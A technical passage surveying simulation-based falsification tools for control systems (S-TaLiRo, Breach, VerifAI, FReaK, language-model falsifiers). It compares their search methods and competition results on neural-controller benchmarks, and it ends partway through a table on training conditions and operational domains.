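S-TaLiRo is a toolbox for Matlab, the engineering software that includes Simulink. The user gives it the name of a Simulink model, the ranges of the starting conditions and inputs, and an MTL formula. The first version offered two optimisers. One imitated the way ants find short paths, and the other was a Monte Carlo random walk, which Abbas and colleagues describe in detail. In outline, with a simulation budget added, the walk is:

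```
x ← a random point in the search space
r ← robustness of the run from x
best ← (x, r)

while r ≥ 0 and simulations remain:
    y ← x moved a random distance in a random direction,
        staying inside the search space
    s ← robustness of the run from y
    if s is below the value in best:  best ← (y, s)
    p ← a random number between 0 and 1
    if p ≤ exp(−β · (s − r)):
        x ← y
        r ← s
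    from time to time, adjust β

return best
```

The test on $p$ decides whether the walk moves to the new point. If the new robustness $s$ is no higher than the old value $r$, the exponential is at least 1 and the walk always moves. If $s$ is higher, the walk still moves sometimes, so it can leave a point that is not a violation even when every nearby point has higher robustness. A larger $\beta$ makes these upward moves less likely. For a rise in robustness from 20 to 22, the walk moves with probability 0.37 if $\beta = 0.5$ and 0.02 if $\beta = 2$.

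Simulated annealing, which later versions of S-TaLiRo offer, is a walk of this kind in which $\beta$ grows over time, so the search explores at first and later rarely accepts a worse proposal. The name comes from the slow cooling of metal, with $1/\beta$ as the temperature. Abbas and colleagues instead raise or lower $\beta$ so that the walk accepts about half its proposals. Adjusting $\beta$ also compensates for the choice of units. Measuring a signal in units a hundred times smaller multiplies every difference in robustness by a hundred, so with a fixed $\beta$ the walk would reject far too many proposals.

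Abbas and colleagues prove that, for a fixed $\beta$, the walk eventually visits points in proportion to $e^{-\beta\rho}$, where $\rho$ is the robustness, so it visits points with low robustness more often. The proof gives little assurance about a real search, because the time to approach that distribution grows with the number of possible inputs. Seven control points with 100 values each allow $10^{14}$ inputs, far more than a budget of a thousand simulations can cover. The evidence that the walk works in practice comes from experiments, where it found violations more consistently than uniform random sampling did. In one example, the transmission had to keep either its speed always below 120 km/h or its engine speed always below 4,500 revolutions per minute. With seven throttle points, S-TaLiRo found a run that exceeded both limits after 41 simulations.

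### Cross-entropy sampling, worked by hand

The cross-entropy method maintains a probability distribution over the search space, whereas a random walk stores only its current point. In each round, the method draws a batch of points from the distribution, simulates them, keeps those with the lowest robustness and fits a new distribution to them. It is named after the measure of mismatch that the fitting step minimises. For a normal distribution, that step consists of calculating the average and standard deviation of the kept points.

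In this invented example, the only parameter is the hour $h$ at which a plane taxis, between 6 and 18. Suppose the robustness is $0.2\,|h - 15.5| - 0.02$. The plane then fails only within six minutes of 3.30 pm, a sixtieth of the range, but the search program isn't given this information. The program starts with a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 3. Each round, it draws six values of $h$ and keeps the three with the lowest robustness (in bold).

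| Round | Mean | Standard deviation | Hours drawn, with robustness in brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 7.9 (1.50), 10.2 (1.04), 11.5 (0.78), **12.8 (0.52)**, **14.1 (0.26)**, **16.9 (0.26)** |
| 2 | 14.6 | 1.7 | 12.2 (0.64), 13.7 (0.34), **14.4 (0.20)**, **15.0 (0.08)**, **16.1 (0.10)**, 17.3 (0.34) |
| 3 | 15.2 | 0.7 | 14.1 (0.26), 14.7 (0.14), 15.0 (0.08), 15.3 (0.02), **15.5 (−0.02)**, 16.2 (0.12) |

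The three hours in bold in round 1 have a mean of 14.6 and a standard deviation of 1.7, and round 2 draws from a distribution with those values. The search finds a violation in round 3, within 18 simulations. By then each draw has about a 10 per cent chance of landing in the failing window, compared with 1.7 per cent for a uniform draw.

If the plane also failed for a few minutes around 7 am, this search would almost certainly miss that failure. After only six simulations, 7 am is more than four standard deviations from the mean of the round 2 distribution, so the program will almost never sample times near it. Running more simulations per round reduces this risk.

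With several parameters, the tester also has to choose a family of distributions. *Falsification of temporal properties of hybrid systems* considers options ranging from dividing the whole input space into cells and learning a probability for each, to factored distributions that model links between only some inputs. Cells can represent separate danger zones, but using ten per parameter produces ten million cells for seven parameters. On a set of benchmarks, the cross-entropy method found violations faster and more consistently than the other optimisers then in S-TaLiRo.

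### PSY-TaLiRo

S-TaLiRo needs Matlab, but researchers in robotics and autonomous systems increasingly work in Python, so Thibeault and colleagues wrote PSY-TaLiRo to run the same kind of search in Python. The user writes a Python function that receives the fixed quantities, a sequence of times and the signal values at those times, and returns the system's outputs. The function can use a Simulink model, a separate simulator or real hardware. Thibeault and colleagues connected PSY-TaLiRo to PX4, an autopilot for small aircraft, and tested requirements such as staying out of exclusion zones during a mission. A software crash in one simulation halts the whole search, so the user has to write code to catch such errors.

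The 2021 version came with uniform random sampling and two optimisers from SciPy, a Python library. Dual annealing combines simulated annealing with local searches from promising points. Basin-hopping makes a random jump, moves downhill to the nearest low point and then accepts or rejects that point. Users can plug in other optimisers or replace robustness with another cost function.

### Breach: corners, triangles and clouds

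Breach also runs in Matlab, with requirements written in STL. Deshmukh and colleagues describe its optimiser as Nelder–Mead, which uses only robustness values and no gradient. For $n$ parameters it keeps $n+1$ points, which form a triangle when there are two parameters. Suppose, for example, that the corners (20, 30), (40, 30) and (30, 50) have robustness 9, 6 and 5. The method reflects the corner with the highest robustness, (20, 30), through the midpoint of the other two, (35, 40), to get (50, 50). If the robustness there is lower than at the other corners, it tries going further in the same direction. If the robustness is no lower than at (20, 30), it tries a point closer to the midpoint, and if that fails too, it shrinks the triangle around the corner with the lowest robustness.

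The triangle moves downhill and adapts its shape to the slope, but it sees only its own neighbourhood. It can settle in a low spot where the robustness is still positive, and on a flat region the corners all have the same value and suggest no direction. The starting point therefore matters a great deal. In the 2019 competition, Breach chose it in three phases:

- It tested up to 64 "corner" inputs, in which every control point takes its lowest or highest value.
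- It filled up the first 100 simulations with points from a Halton sequence, which spreads points evenly without using random numbers. For a single parameter the sequence runs 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8, 5/8, each new point falling in a gap. For hours between 6 and 18 that means 12, 9, 15, 7.5 and 13.5.
- It sorted all these points by robustness and started Nelder–Mead from the best.

Breach often found a violation in its first two phases. The track where teams chose their own signals had 18 requirements on the transmission, a wind turbine and a line of five cars. On 16 of them, Breach's median successful search ended within 100 simulations, before Nelder–Mead began, so robustness played no part in choosing those inputs. Ernst and colleagues note that a violation Breach finds consistently this early is probably an easy one. The transmission's speed limit of 120 is a partial exception, since random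 sampling has failed to violate it in later competitions. Breach violated it in all 50 searches after 11 simulations, because full throttle is a corner of the search space.

CMA-ES, another optimiser that testers use with Breach, works like the cross-entropy method with a normal distribution, but it also learns how the parameters should vary together. If robustness falls only when the throttle goes up and the brake goes down, the distribution stretches in that direction, and the next batch contains more such combinations. CMA-ES uses only the ranking of the samples, so multiplying all the robustness values by a hundred changes nothing. ForeSee, which extends Breach, offers only CMA-ES because it outperformed the other optimisers in its developers' experience. An earlier paper, *Two Layered Falsification of Hybrid Systems guided by Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2018), lists simulated annealing,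 Nelder–Mead and CMA-ES as the usual choices.

Breach grew out of parameter synthesis, which sorts whole regions of parameters instead of looking for one unsafe point. In *Parameter Synthesis for Hybrid Systems with an Application to Simulink Models*, Donzé, Krogh and Rajhans divide the parameters into safe, unsafe and uncertain sets. They use sensitivity analysis, which estimates from a simulation how far the run would move if a parameter changed slightly. If a run stays a metre away from the unsafe states and no change of parameter within a small region can move it by more than half a metre, the whole region is safe. The reachable sets they compute are approximations, so for a complex system the label "safe" is not a proof. Sensitivity analysis also requires computing how the system responds to small changes, which is hard when a simulator renders an image and a network interprets it.

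Breach can also search for parameters in the requirement, which is called requirement mining. An engineer who doesn't know what top speed to specify can use it to look for the lowest limit $c$ for which the search finds no violation of $\Box(v < c)$. The limit isn't guaranteed to hold, because a better optimiser might find a violation that this search missed.

### VerifAI: searching over scenes

S-TaLiRo and Breach were designed for systems whose inputs are a few numbers and curves. For a controller with a camera, VerifAI searches over semantic features of the scene, such as the time of day, and the simulator renders the pixels. The user can build this search space from simple parts. For example, Dreossi and colleagues describe one car by combining a two-dimensional range for position with a one-dimensional range for heading, and they describe several cars with an array of these.

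Plain ranges have a drawback, which Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Scenic*, illustrate with traffic. If a program places a dozen cars independently at random, some will face sideways and others will overlap. Scenic is a programming language for describing scenes that avoids this. A Scenic program defines a probability distribution over scenes, and each execution draws one. This short program puts one car in view of another:

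```
ego = Car
Car offset by (Range(-3, 3), Range(15, 30))
```

The first line creates the car that carries the camera. Because the program doesn't specify a position, Scenic picks a random point on the road and turns the car to face the direction of traffic. The second line places another car 15 to 30 m ahead and up to 3 m to either side, again facing along the road. The user can add hard constraints, which every scene must meet, and soft ones, which need to hold only with a given probability. The user can also specify how cars and pedestrians behave over time.

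The TaxiNet study used only six features, but independent ranges for cloud and rain would still have included heavy rain from a clear sky. Fremont and colleagues wrote a Scenic program that put no rain in two thirds of the scenes. In the rest, it set rain between 25 and 100 per cent and allowed only clouds that can produce rain.

A Scenic program can also start from a known accident. In March 2017, in Tempe, Arizona, a human driver turning left at an intersection hit an autonomous car that was going straight. Stopped traffic had hidden each car from the other. Dreossi and colleagues wrote a program that recreates the scene with small changes in the cars' positions. They then simulated a roadside system that warned the autonomous car, and used the variations to determine how early the warning had to come.

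Scenic originally could not be used for guided search, because a program's distribution was fixed and a guided search has to change it as results come in. For the TaxiNet study, Fremont and colleagues added external parameters, whose values come from a separate sampler. With these, a program can draw the colours of two cars from a realistic fixed distribution while an optimiser chooses the distance between them.

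VerifAI's samplers include uniform random sampling and Halton sequences, which ignore the results of earlier runs, and cross-entropy sampling and Bayesian optimisation, which use them. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the robustness values so far and uses it to predict the robustness at each untried point, with an uncertainty. If the model predicts 0.5 at one point with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 0.8 at another with a standard deviation of 0.6, the optimiser simulates the second, even though its predicted value is higher. Under a normal distribution, the second point has a 9 per cent chance of having negative robustness, compared with less than one in a million for the first. This is the simplest form of search with a surrogate model, and it suits simulators that take minutes per run, because choosing each point takes little time compared with simulating it.

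Robustness-guided search is not always better than random sampling. *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) gives results for PSY-TaLiRo with a form of Bayesian optimisation. When teams could choose their own signals, none of its ten searches found a violation of the transmission's speed limit of 120, and neither did ten random searches. For three requirements that limit the car's speed while the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute, PSY-TaLiRo needed more simulations on average than random sampling. The comparison is somewhat unfair to PSY-TaLiRo, which had 1,500 simulations for all the transmission's requirements together, while random sampling had 1,500 for each.

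The score that guides VerifAI need not be robustness. To test their pole-balancing network, Dreossi and colleagues used the reward function it was trained with. They also used VerifAI to look for training setups that succeed, for a car that has to build up momentum to climb a hill. They searched over training algorithms and amounts of training data, and flipped the sign of the score so that a "violation" was a network that had learned to reach the top.

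### The error table

VerifAI stores its counterexamples in an error table, with a row for each counterexample and a column for each feature. For ordered features, such as distance or time of day, it can apply principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the failures vary most. If the failing starting positions lie along a slanted line in a plot of offset against heading, the analysis will find that line, and the engineer can see that the combination of the two matters. For unordered features, such as colour, the tool lists the most common values. The analysis can help an engineer understand a failure after the search, or direct the sampler towards a region during the search.

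A table of failures alone can mislead. If eight out of ten failures involve an orange vehicle, that suggests the colour is the cause only if orange vehicles are less common across all the simulated scenes. A guided sampler makes this worse, because it returns to the conditions in which it first found low robustness and fills the table with similar rows. The table in the TaxiNet study avoids the problem by storing every run, passed or failed, with its robustness. Because there were only six features, Fremont and colleagues could plot robustness against each one and did not need the automatic analysis.

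### What the user supplies and what the tool observes

| Tool | The user supplies | The tool observes | Search methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-TaLiRo | A Simulink model or Matlab function, ranges, control points, a temporal-logic formula | Output signals | Random walk, simulated annealing, ant colony, cross-entropy |
| PSY-TaLiRo | A Python function that runs the system, ranges, control points, an STL formula | Output signals and their times | Uniform random, dual annealing, basin-hopping, or the user's own |
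| Breach | A Simulink model or a link to another simulator, ranges, signal shapes, an STL formula | Output signals | Corners, Halton, Nelder–Mead, CMA-ES |
| VerifAI | A simulator with a connection to VerifAI, the controller's code, ranges or a Scenic program, and an MTL formula or other score | The path of the simulated system | Uniform random, Halton, cross-entropy, Bayesian optimisation |

VerifAI needs the controller's code only so that the simulator can run it. All four tools treat the system as a black box, so a counterexample doesn't show which part of the system caused the failure.

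S-TaLiRo can use some internal structure if the user provides it. The transmission's gear logic has modes such as "steady", "upshifting" and "downshifting", with no natural numerical distance between them. Abbas and colleagues count the switches needed to get from the current mode to the one named in the requirement, which gives the search some guidance where robustness would otherwise be flat. The method needs a diagram of the modes, which engineers draw for gearboxes but which doesn't come with a trained network.

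### Maintenance in 2025 and 2026

S-TaLiRo is now used mainly inside newer tools. Two tools that build on it, ARIsTEO and ATheNA, entered the 2025 competition. PSY-TaLiRo also entered, with two optimisers that its 2021 version lacked: the Bayesian method described above and Part-X, which also estimates how much of the search space may contain violations.

Breach itself did not enter the 2025 competition, but two of the tools that did, ForeSee and FlexiFal, use it. ForeSee runs on top of Breach, and FlexiFal uses it to compute robustness. Breach's home page at the French laboratory Verimag was still online in July 2026 and directed users to the code on GitHub. Donzé (2020) reported in *BreachFlows* that car companies used Breach and that the company Decyphir was developing an extension for industry.

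The evidence that VerifAI is still maintained is less direct. Researchers were still using Scenic in October 2025, when *David vs. Goliath* (2025) compared how well language models of different sizes write Scenic programs for the driving simulator CARLA. But Scenic also works without VerifAI, so this doesn't show that anyone maintains VerifAI's samplers and error-table analysis. Anyone starting a project with VerifAI should first check that it runs with current versions of Python and their simulator.

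## Searches that model the system, use gradients or ask a language model

Random walks, Nelder–Mead and the cross-entropy method use only the robustness value of each run. A simulation also records how every output changed over time, which shows how the system responds to its inputs. Several newer falsifiers use that record, and others use derivatives, a simplified copy of the controller or the names of the signals. These methods are designed to find a violation with fewer simulations or with simulations that take less computation, but each relies on an assumption about the system that random sampling does not require.

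### Surrogate models

A surrogate model is a fast approximation of the simulated system, fitted to earlier runs. The falsifier searches the surrogate for an input that breaks the requirement, then tries that input on the real simulator. If the real run also breaks the requirement, the search ends. If not, the falsifier adds the run to its data, refits the surrogate and searches again. A poor surrogate wastes simulations but cannot produce a false counterexample, because the falsifier checks every candidate on the real simulator.

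ARIsTEO's developers built it for simulators that take hours per run. In the yearly competition, as Khandait and colleagues describe it, the tool predicts each output $y$ from its two previous values and two earlier values of the input $u$. For a system with one input, that gives

$$y_k = a_1\,y_{k-1} + a_2\,y_{k-2} + b_1\,u_{k-2} + b_2\,u_{k-3}.$$

A single run of the original model is enough to fit the first set of coefficients. S-TaLiRo then runs its search on the formula, which takes almost no time to evaluate. But the formula is linear, so it cannot represent a gearbox that changes down only below a certain speed.

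FlexiFal fits a decision tree that predicts robustness directly from the input parameters. Each leaf corresponds to a set of input ranges, for example a first throttle setting above 80 per cent and a first brake setting below 50. FlexiFal takes the leaf with the lowest predicted robustness and simulates inputs from those ranges. An engineer can read the ranges, which is an advantage over most surrogates. However, the developers chose the amount of initial data for the competition by trial and error, aiming for the smallest amount that still led to a violation. On a new system, an engineer would also have to run simulations for that tuning.

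FReaK also uses a linear model, but adds functions of the state as extra variables so that the model can capture some nonlinear behaviour. The idea goes back to the mathematician Bernard Koopman. Take an invented system with two states:

$$x_{k+1} = 0.9\,x_k, \qquad y_{k+1} = 0.5\,y_k + x_k^2.$$

The squared term makes the system nonlinear. With $z = x^2$ as a third variable, the equations become $z_{k+1} = 0.81\,z_k$ and $y_{k+1} = 0.5\,y_k + z_k$, and the whole system is linear. Kötz and colleagues point out that for nonlinear systems in general, there may be no finite list of extra variables that makes the model exact. FReaK uses up to 20, so its model can still have some error.

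A linear model makes the search much easier. FReaK computes the reachable set, which contains every state that the model can reach under any permitted input. It translates the requirement into linear inequalities and binary variables, which represent choices such as which part of an "or" holds. A standard solver then finds the path with the lowest robustness in the whole reachable set, so it avoids the local minima where Nelder–Mead can get stuck. To keep the problem small, FReaK usually takes one time step per control point, so a 100-second run with ten control points has ten-second steps. Five-second steps were too coarse for the engine benchmark, so the developers had to use one-second steps.

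Kötz and colleagues fit a nonlinear model instead. Their tool, FalConN, uses a neural differential equation,

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = f_\theta(x, u, t),$$

in which a small neural network $f_\theta$ computes how fast the state changes. Training solves the equation from a recorded starting point, compares the resulting path with the recorded one and adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce the difference. A genetic search then looks for a short formula that behaves like the network, built from arithmetic, exponentials, sines and cosines. The formula has exact derivatives, so an optimal-control solver can adjust the whole input signal at once to lower a smoothed version of the robustness.

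This approach assumes that the system changes smoothly. Kötz and colleagues tested it only on a neural network controller that levitates a magnet, partly because that benchmark doesn't switch between modes. They leave systems that switch modes, such as those with gear changes, to future work.

### Gradients and sensitivity

A falsifier that knows how the robustness changes with each parameter can move downhill without first simulating the neighbouring points. If both the plant and the controller are differentiable, the chain rule gives this gradient. Let the state evolve as $x_{k+1} = F(x_k, g(x_k))$, where $g$ is the controller and $F$ is the plant. For a single state variable, each step multiplies a small change in the state by

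$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x} + \frac{\partial F}{\partial u}\,g'(x_k).$$

Suppose this factor is 1.1 at every step for a taxiing plane, and that the plane comes closest to breaking its requirement at step 10, with 0.3 m to spare. A change in the starting offset then grows to $1.1^{10} \approx 2.6$ times its original size by step 10, so moving the start outwards by 0.12 m should use up the margin. A random walk would need trial and error to find both the direction and the distance.

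In 2019, Shakiba Yaghoubi and Georgios Fainekos proposed "gray-box" adversarial testing for control systems with machine-learning components, meaning that the search can see some of the system's internals. A falsifier that uses gradients needs the network's derivatives and a differentiable model of the plant, which a flight simulator that renders camera images doesn't normally provide. The gradient also describes only the neighbourhood of the current run, so a search that follows it can still end at a low point that isn't a violation.

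In *NExG*, Goyal, Dewaskar and Duggirala (2022) train a neural network on simulated runs, so their method needs only the simulator. The network predicts the inverse sensitivity, which is the change in the starting state that would move the state at time $t$ by a given amount. The tester picks an unsafe target state and a time. The program simulates a run from a random start and measures the gap between the target and the state the run reached at that time. It then uses the network to shift the start to close a fraction $s$ of the gap, repeats the shift $p$ times and simulates again to correct the accumulated error.

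If the predictions were perfect, each simulation would multiply the gap by $1 - sp$. With $s = 0.1$ and $p = 5$, the gap would halve each time, so a gap of 4 m would fall below 5 cm after seven simulations. Goyal and colleagues prove that the search still approaches the target at a similar rate if the prediction errors are small and neighbouring runs separate or converge at a limited rate. They warn that the search can fail badly if the system is chaotic or the network is inaccurate.

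In the reported tests on 20 systems with neural controllers and up to six state variables, NExG found violations in far fewer iterations than S-TaLiRo. The main measure of effort counts only the simulations during the search and leaves out those needed to produce NExG's training data. In these experiments, that data came from 40 starting points with ten close neighbours each, or 440 runs per system. This extra work makes sense for an engineer who wants to test many requirements on the same system, because the learned sensitivity does not depend on the requirement.

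### A cheap stand-in for the controller

A large network can itself take up much of the simulation time. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems*, measured this for a simulated car that a network steers along a road. Over 50 falsification trials, the network took 409 seconds, the car model 74 seconds and the search algorithm 36 seconds. Their tool, Synthify, replaces the network with a simple program during the search. For the car, the program was a single line,

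$$\delta = 0.207\,\eta - 0.313\,d - 0.272,$$

where $\delta$ is the steering command, $\eta$ the angle between the car and the road, and $d$ the distance from the centreline. To find the coefficients, Synthify repeatedly changes them at random, compares the program's commands with the network's and shifts the coefficients in the directions that reduce the difference. Simulated annealing then searches the system with the program in control. When it finds a violation, Synthify repeats the run with the original network. If the network passes, Synthify uses that run to refine the program.

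Synthify also divides the requirement into parts. The car has four limits, because it must keep its angle within 90 degrees and its distance within 2 m on either side. In the 50 trials, PSY-TaLiRo found violations of only the two angle limits. Synthify usually works on the part with the lowest robustness so far, but sometimes picks a part at random so that it doesn't keep returning to the easiest one.

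Shi and colleagues compared Synthify with PSY-TaLiRo on eight systems with controllers trained by reinforcement learning. With the same number of trials, Synthify's success rate was 83.5 per cent higher on average, and it finished the trials 5.6 times as fast. It found a single violation 12.8 times as fast, and its violations covered 137.7 per cent more of the requirements' parts. Because Synthify both uses the simple program and divides the requirement, either could have raised the success rate. The faster trials must come mainly from the simple program, and the wider coverage probably comes from dividing the requirement.

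The possible speedup depends on how much of each trial's running time the network takes. For the car, eliminating that time entirely would make each trial at most 4.7 times as fast. If the simulator took 90 per cent of the time, as it might when it has to render images, the limit would be about 1.1 times. The method also assumes that a linear formula can roughly imitate the controller, which is plausible when the network receives a few numbers, such as an angle and a distance, but seems implausible when it receives an image.

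### Reinforcement learning and language models

CRLFal, the reinforcement-learning tool from the 2026 competition, chooses its inputs during the run, so the simulator must be able to advance in steps. It trains two networks. The actor chooses the next input from the system's current output, and the critic estimates how much reward that choice will eventually bring. Training shifts the actor towards choices that the critic rates highly, and what the actor learns in one run carries over to the next.

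With at most 100 simulations per search, CRLFal found a violation of all ten transmission requirements in every search, averaging 13 to 53 simulations depending on the requirement. With the same signal format, random sampling needed fewer simulations on three of the ten. Training a network during the search therefore helped mainly on the harder requirements. CRLFal has no results for the magnet or the steam condenser, the competition's two systems with neural controllers.

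GLLMPro, also new in 2026, uses a language model to propose inputs. The prompt contains the requirement, the names and ranges of the inputs, and the robustness of the inputs the tool has already tried. In the competition, GLLMPro used an August 2025 version of GPT-5, which returned up to eight candidates at a time. The tool discards candidates that are malformed, out of range or already tried, and simulates the rest.

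LLM-Falsifier, by Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, works similarly but requests one candidate at a time. Its fullest prompt also includes samples of the output signals and the instant that determined the robustness. A language model can use information about cars from its training to choose the first input, when a conventional optimiser has no information yet. For the speed limit of 120, the small open model gpt-oss-20b produced the reasoning "Need high throttle and low brake to exceed 120 speed." Its first input was full throttle with no braking, which broke the limit.

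### The competition's neural benchmarks

In the competition, each tool gets ten searches per requirement, with up to 1,500 simulations each. Teams run their tools on their own machines and submit the inputs they found, and the organisers replay most of these to check them. The organisers report the number of successful searches and the average number of simulations in those searches. When a tool often fails, that average can understate the simulations needed per violation. With signals of its own choice, ARIsTEO succeeded in four of ten searches on the first magnet requirement in 2025, after about 50 simulations on average. If the six failed searches used their full budget, ARIsTEO used about 2,300 simulations per violation.

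The magnet hovers above a coil, and a neural network controls the current to move the magnet to a target position $Ref$ between 1 and 3. Requirement NN sets a tolerance of $0.005 + 0.03\,|Ref|$, or 0.065 when the target is 2. Whenever the magnet's distance from the target exceeds this tolerance, it must come within the tolerance in the next two seconds and stay there for one second. Raising the factor 0.03, which the organisers call β, to 0.04 allows larger errors and makes a violation harder to find. A third requirement, NNx, keeps the target close to 2 and limits the magnet's path during the first three seconds.

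The other neural controller is a recurrent network, so its output depends on earlier inputs as well as the current one. It balances the energy and cooling water in a steam condenser (SC), a benchmark from Yaghoubi and Fainekos (2019). The pressure must stay between 87 and 87.5 from 30 to 35 seconds into the run. The falsifier can vary the steam flow only between 3.99 and 4.01.

The table gives the number of successful searches out of ten, with the average number of simulations in brackets. "Free" means the teams designed their own signals within the rules, and "fixed" means all tools used the same format. A dash means no result. GLLMPro's figures are from 2026, and all the others are from the 2025 report by Khandait and colleagues.

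| Tool | NN, free | NN, fixed | NN β = 0.04, free | NN β = 0.04, fixed | NNx, free | NNx, fixed | SC, free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 10 (38.6) | 10 (277.2) | – | – | – | 8 (457.1) | – |
| ARIsTEO | 4 (49.8) | 10 (96.0) | 0 | 2 (62.5) | 0 | 10 (61.9) | 0 |
| ATheNA | 10 (321.9) | 10 (58.0) | 0 | 3 (991.3) | 0 | 10 (239.3) | 0 |
| ForeSee | 10 (115.1) | 10 (115.1) | 8 (237.5) | 8 (237.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
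| FReaK | 10 (2.0) | 10 (37.2) | 10 (30.9) | 10 (534.0) | 10 (192.3) | 10 (165.3) | 10 (45.1) |
| PSY-TaLiRo | 10 (366.9) | 10 (75.9) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 (143.7) | 0 |
| GLLMPro | – | 10 (158.2) | – | 10 (170.1) | – | – | – |

FReaK is the only tool with ten successes in every column. It was also the only one to find a violation in the condenser, which suggests that modelling the dynamics helps when the failure depends on the input's history. It found that violation with signals of its own design, and no tool succeeded with the fixed format of 20 constant segments. FReaK did not take part in 2026, and no tool falsified the condenser that year.

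Small differences in the table mean little. ForeSee succeeded in eight of ten searches on the β = 0.04 requirement with fixed signals in 2025 and in five in 2026, although the organisers describe the same settings in both years. Eight successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 44 to 97 per cent. The organisers name no winner in either year, because no tool had a clear advantage over all the others and several teams submitted only partial results.

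FalConN did not compete, but Kötz and colleagues tested it on the three magnet requirements with a budget of ten simulations. It found a violation in all ten searches for NN, after 3.0 simulations on average, in all ten for NN with β = 0.04, after 2.4, and in six for NNx, after 4.8. For the first two requirements, however, its solver could change the target every 0.2 seconds, while the competition requires at least three seconds between jumps. The solver violated them by moving the target so often that the magnet never settled, and probably no controller could meet the requirements under those conditions. The results show that a learned model of the magnet can be accurate enough to plan with after one or two runs, but they aren't comparable with those in the table.

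Since 2025, the competition has also included five synthetic models, SB1 to SB5. A program called FalBenchGen generates each model by training a recurrent network on signals that satisfy a chosen formula. The network stands in for the whole system, so these models test the falsifiers rather than any controller. No tool has falsified SB2 in either year. SB2 requires that, at every moment, the output either is above 90 or falls below 50 within six seconds. Both conditions must fail together to violate the requirement, so the output has to be at 90 or less and then stay at 50 or more for six seconds. The failed searches do not show whether the tools were too weak or the network never violates the requirement.

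Results on the other synthetic models vary widely. In 2026, CRLFal found a violation of SB5's requirement in all ten searches, after nine simulations on average, while ForeSee found one in four searches. In 2025, FlexiFal averaged between 4,000 and 7,000 simulations on SB1, SB4 and SB5, well above the limit of 1,500, so its success rates on these models can't be compared with those of the other tools.

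### When guidance is worth its cost

Random sampling did better than most guided tools on NN when teams could design their own signals. It found a violation every time, after about 39 simulations, while ATheNA and PSY-TaLiRo with one of its two optimisers needed more than 300. Only FReaK and PSY-TaLiRo's other optimiser, Part-X, were faster than random sampling, and Part-X averaged 15. When the signal format was fixed, random sampling needed 277 simulations and every guided tool in the table needed fewer. The fixed format lets the target jump only twice in 40 seconds, which probably makes violations rarer and guidance more useful.

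Three harder columns in the table have no random baseline: β = 0.04 with each kind of signal, and the condenser. The organisers also did not run random sampling on NNx with free signals. FReaK's ten successes on the condenser are impressive next to the other tools' failures, but nobody knows how many random simulations it would take to find the same violation with FReaK's signals. Testing this would take little compute, and without the test the value of the linear model on this benchmark remains uncertain.

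Counting simulations also ignores the time a tool spends choosing each one. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues report that LLM-Falsifier took 82 seconds per simulation on the transmission, using gpt-5-mini at high reasoning effort. One requirement limits the car's speed to 35 for the first four seconds if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute. To find a violation, LLM-Falsifier needed 3.3 simulations on average, or about 270 seconds, and random sampling needed 74 simulations. Random sampling is therefore quicker if each simulation takes less than about four seconds. If each takes an hour, LLM-Falsifier finishes almost three days sooner. FReaK's solver and FalConN's training also take time, so those tools suit slow simulators too.

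### Does the language model remember the benchmarks?

In 2026, GLLMPro broke the transmission's speed limit of 120 on its first simulation in all ten searches, while random sampling never broke it. The transmission has been a public benchmark since 2015. The competition publishes its models and validation results, and its reports include ATheNA's manually written hints, such as keeping the throttle high for this requirement. GPT-5 may have seen some of this material in training, and GLLMPro kept the original signal names, which would make a familiar benchmark easy for GPT-5 to recognise.

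General knowledge could explain the result just as well, because anyone who has driven a car would think to try full throttle. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues tested how much the wording matters by removing it. When they gave the model gpt-5-nano only numbered inputs, their ranges and past robustness values, it found an input that broke the speed limit in nine of ten searches, after an average of 25.2 simulations. When they included the signal names and the formula, it found one in every search, after an average of 1.4 simulations. The words therefore help a great deal, but the experiment doesn't show whether they prompt the model to reason about cars or to recall a published solution.

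The magnet results give little sign that the language models remembered solutions. GLLMPro needed 158 and 170 simulations on average for its two magnet requirements, whereas a remembered solution should have worked almost at once. LLM-Falsifier, which could design its signals freely and run at most 100 simulations per search, falsified NN in one search out of ten and never falsified the β = 0.04 version or the condenser requirement. The names were also less helpful for the magnet, since it is not obvious which target positions would unsettle it.

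NNx is a puzzling exception, because LLM-Falsifier falsified it on the first simulation in every search, even without names or a formula, while ARIsTEO, ATheNA, ForeSee and PSY-TaLiRo all failed with free signals. Perhaps the language model's first input was very regular, such as the same extreme value at every control point, which a random sampler would almost never draw. If so, testing the corners of the search space first, as Breach does, might work equally well.

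GLLMPro can also do worse than random sampling. To falsify the requirement that the gearbox hold fourth gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it, GLLMPro needed 161 simulations on average, while random sampling needed 48. Newer models may well improve on these figures, since Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues found that larger models with more reasoning effort did better on most benchmarks.

A tester could separate memory from reasoning by giving the language model a system that has never been online, or by swapping the names of two signals in a public one. If, after the swap, the model kept pressing the brake labelled "throttle" even as the robustness rose, its success would depend on the names. The synthetic models come close to such a test, because they are recent and their outputs have names such as $b_1$ and $b_2$, but GLLMPro has no results for any of them.

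## When a violation is out of distribution, and when it is real

Before deciding what to fix, an engineer needs to know whether the controller's training covered the conditions of the run, and whether the system will ever meet those conditions outside the simulator. The engineer cannot tell either from a negative robustness value.

### Training conditions, operational domain and search space

The training conditions are the conditions in the data or simulations from which the controller learned. The operational domain contains the conditions under which the system is meant to work. The search space contains the conditions the tester allows the falsifier to try. These three sets can overlap in any way.

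Suppose that only the time of day matters. A taxiing network learned from images taken between 8 am and 7 pm, the plane is meant to taxi between 6 am and 6 pm, and the tester searches from 7 am to 8 pm. Failures could then occur at any of these times:

| Time of failure | Training conditions | Operational domain | Search space | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.30 am | Outside | Inside | Outside | The search cannot find it |
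| 7.30 am | Outside | Inside | Inside | Unfamiliar conditions that the plane will meet |
| 2 pm | Inside | Inside | Inside | Familiar conditions that the plane will meet |
| 6.30 pm | Inside | Outside | Inside | Familiar conditions, but no taxiing planned |
| 7.30 pm | Outside | Outside | Inside | Unfamiliar conditions, and no taxiing planned |

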